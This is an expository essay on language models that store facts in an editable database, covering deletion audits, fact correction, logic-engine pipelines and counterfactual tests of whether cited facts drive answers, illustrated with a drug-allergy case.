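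### A successor with freer facts

Many facts don't fit the pattern of thing, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), a successor, lets the database hold any short stretch of text. To look up a fact, software takes the list of numbers that the network has computed at that point and finds the stored text whose numbers match best, so the model no longer writes out a query. The researchers had a program write a question for every marked fact, and trained the network so that its numbers just before a fact resemble its numbers for the matching question.

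The new model, which has 360 million weights, answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. An ordinary model of the same size answered 0.3%, and a rebuilt version of the earlier design answered 5.6%. The new model's score is in line with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the comparison favors the small model because it uses lookups, and the benchmark is meant to measure what a model knows without looking anything up. With lookups switched off, it scored 0.7%. It also passed the same forgetting test as its predecessor.

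Feldman and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes on PopQA came from fetching the wrong text. Fewer came from not looking anything up, and very few came from misusing a correct entry. Making the model look something up before every answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points.

The freer design makes the database harder to maintain. A person can read each stored text and see which document it came from, but a list of numbers determines when the model will fetch it. The database also has an entry for every marked passage, about 240 million from Wikipedia alone, so a fact that ten articles mention has ten entries. Correcting it means finding all ten, much as a clinic that wrote a separate rule for each cephalosporin would have to find every rule.

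### An audit of deleted facts

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a model could still answer questions about a fact after it was deleted from the database. They asked Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model each question under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. A correct answer with lookups off must come from the weights. If the model answers correctly after the deletion only when lookups are on, the answer must come from something else in the database.

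They ran 12,228 such comparisons on the original database and on twelve small ones that they built to make deletion difficult. Each deletion removed the fact under all its known names. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. With lookups on, the result depended on what else the database held:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
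|---|---|---|
| Original, 54.6 million entries | about 46% | about 1% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | about 3% |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33% | about 6% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | about 7% |
| Other facts with the same answer added | about 33% | about 14% |

In the last kind of database, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The lookup for the capital then returned another entry, which gave the city as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The answer was still available from that entry, just as the inferred allergy comes back while F2, F5 and R1 remain. The model kept about two-fifths of its accuracy with these databases. This is a much worse result than the headline figure of 13.6% suggests, because that figure mostly counts questions the model had already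 got wrong with the database intact.

These figures may be inflated because the audit set the software to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the lookup. With a strict cut-off, some lookups would have failed, and the model might not have answered.

The 0.11% figure, by contrast, may understate what the model retains in its weights. The software pushed the model toward making lookups, and in the audit's example a lookup with no database behind it returned "unknown". The model may then fail to answer because the lookup failed, even if traces of the fact remain in its weights. That would help to explain why the same model could complete 38.5% of the T-REx statements with its database off, although the questions also differed. A clinic legally required to delete a patient's data would want to know whether such traces remained.

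Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything that closely resembles the target, or storing other names for a fact as pointers to a single entry. Deleting everything similar is risky because it would also delete similar facts that are true. For example, "cefazolin is a cephalosporin" closely resembles "cephalexin is a cephalosporin". Using pointers follows the older advice to state each fact in one place.

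### Correcting facts that several answers depend on

In their main test, Zhao and colleagues removed facts but did not correct them. Noonan and colleagues, from the same group at Cornell, tested corrections in August 2026 with a system called KBEVO. A single model reads documents and writes a database of facts, then answers questions by looking up facts in that database, often several in a row.

The researchers trained the model on both jobs together by trial and error. For each question, the model wrote four versions of the database and tried eight answers with each. Each answer's reward depended on how closely its words matched the right answer, and each database received the average reward of its eight answers. Across four sets of questions, the larger version, built on Qwen3-4B, got an average of 46.6% exactly right. Search-R1, a method that searches ordinary text, got 49.0%, and the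 bare model got 11.5%.

They then changed the facts behind 100 of 1,000 multi-step questions and, in a second test, behind 356, the most they could change without creating contradictions in the database. Without retraining, KBEVO remained well ahead of Search-R1 in both tests, so the model could work with the altered facts when an answer depended on a chain of them.

The comparison was uneven, however. For this test, the researchers filled KBEVO's database directly with the facts that the questions needed, already in the right form. Search-R1 had to find the same facts in longer passages, which the software cut off after 1,024 characters. The test sets also mixed questions about changed and unchanged facts. In the first set, 900 of the 1,000 questions were about unchanged facts, so an overall score mostly reflects those. A clearer measure would count only the questions about changed facts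 and report how often the model gave the new answer, the old one, or neither.

### Leaving the conclusions to a logic engine

In all three approaches so far, the network draws the conclusions. The fourth gives it only the language. It turns a doctor's words into facts and questions, an ordinary inference engine works out what follows, and the network puts the result back into words. For Ana, it would work like this:

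1. The record says: "Hives with amoxicillin as a child. Took Keflex last year, no problems." Keflex is a brand of cephalexin.
2. The model writes two statements: Ana has reacted to amoxicillin, and Ana has taken cephalexin without a reaction.
3. The engine applies the clinic's rules and produces a list of candidates with a support record for each conclusion.
4. The model turns the support record into a sentence for the doctor.

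Facts and rules remain separate statements that people can add, remove and correct, and the engine's trace is as faithful as MYCIN's. The weak points are the second and fourth steps. If the model misses the sentence about Keflex, the engine will reach a wrong conclusion even though it applies its rules correctly. If the model misses the hives, the engine will find nothing against amoxicillin and offer it.

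*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tests this arrangement. A language model translates a logic puzzle into a formal language, and a solver works out the answer. If the solver can't run the translation, it returns an error message and the model tries again. Over five sets of puzzles, the combination did 39.2% better on average than the model answering directly, and 18.4% better than the model reasoning step by step in words.

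The averages hide large differences between the sets, mostly due to translation. On one set of simple, artificial puzzles, GPT-4 did better reasoning in words (about 99%) than with the solver (about 83%). On puzzles from the American law school admission test, the solver raised accuracy only from about 35% to 43%. It could run only about 40% of GPT-4's translations of those puzzles, even after corrections, and only about 60% of the ones it ran gave the right answer. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. With any model, though, a solver reports an error when a translation breaks the rules of the solver's language, but it cannot detect a translation that is well formed and false.

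KBEVO gives a more recent measure of false translations, since its model also turns text into statements. Noonan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the statements with the documents. Before the trial-and-error training, 1.5% of the larger model's statements had no support in the text. Afterwards 6.2% had none, although the answers had improved. That error rate might be tolerable for trivia but not for allergy records. The training rewarded right answers, and the model used only about 5% of its statements in answering, so a false statement usually did not lower its reward. Removing the unsupported statements raised the share of right answers from 41.2% to 43.6%.

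Hospitals might want a language model despite this risk because it can read allergies that doctors have typed as free text, which the Korean checking service could not use. HELIOT (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2024), a prototype for allergy and drug-reaction alerts, combines such a model with a store of information about drugs. In a first evaluation on invented patients, with answers that experts had checked, it made no errors in repeated runs.

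HELIOT's perfect score on invented records is a reason to test it on real ones, which contain entries like "rash?" and entries that contradict each other. The score also doesn't show which statements the alerts depended on. HELIOT has no logic engine between the notes and the alert, so the language model judges whether a past reaction matters for a new drug. An allergist who disagreed with how it treats cross-reactions would have no rule like R1 to edit. If the model only read the notes and passed its statements to rules like Ana's, the allergist could edit those rules, and a nurse could confirm each new statement before the engine used it.

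### Changing the cited fact

A language model can give a reason for any answer, and the reason may sound right whether or not it had any influence. Reading the reason more carefully doesn't settle the matter. The decisive test is to change the cited fact and ask again:

1. Record the answer and the facts it cites.
2. Replace one of those facts with a different one, and leave everything else as it was.
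3. Ask the same question.
4. Compare the new answer with the one that the changed fact requires.

Suppose a model's advice to Ana's doctor is to avoid cephalexin because it is a cephalosporin. A tester changes the stored fact so that cephalexin belongs to the macrolides, an unrelated class of antibiotics. Ana's own program would now offer the drug, because R2 no longer applies. If the model's advice stays the same, it did not depend on the class given as the reason. The model may have learned "penicillin allergy, so no cephalexin" as a single association during training. Another stored fact could be responsible, such as F9, a directly entered cephalosporin allergy, so the tester has to check for other support before attributing the advice to the weights.

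Replacing a fact is a stronger test than deleting it. After a deletion, a model may decline to answer just because a lookup failed, while a replacement shows whether the answer changes to match the new fact. Testers should also change a fact that the model did not cite, which should not change the answer.

Raeesi and Roed's audit is the deletion version of this test. On the original database, the share of correct answers fell from about 46% to about 1%, so nearly all of them had depended on the deleted entry or its aliases. In some of the built databases, once the entry for the American capital was gone, the nearest remaining entry about the United States gave its largest city, and the model answered "New York City". The answer depended on a true entry that the lookup had returned, but that entry answered a different question. An engine running R2 can't make this mistake, because it treats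 "largest city" and "capital" as different terms, however similar their meanings.

Noonan and colleagues' altered questions are the replacement version, with the limits already described. They also tried an easier check, in which Gemini read each answer next to the lookups behind it. Gemini judged that the lookups fully supported 48% of the answers before the trial-and-error training and 55% afterwards. So even after training, in a system built to answer from a database, nearly half the answers contained something the model had not looked up. The check could also have passed answers that didn't depend on the lookups. If the model already knew an answer and looked it up as well, the lookup would appear to support the answer, and only changing the database entry would reveal that the model didn't need it.

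The same test would suit HELIOT. If it withholds an alert because a note records that the patient has since taken the drug safely, a tester can delete that sentence from an invented record, and the alert should appear. With a logic engine, the test is hardly necessary for the conclusion, but it is still useful for the explanation that the language model writes for the doctor. If removing F5 makes the engine put cephalexin back on the list, but the explanation still includes a warning about cross-reactions, the warning came from the model's weights.
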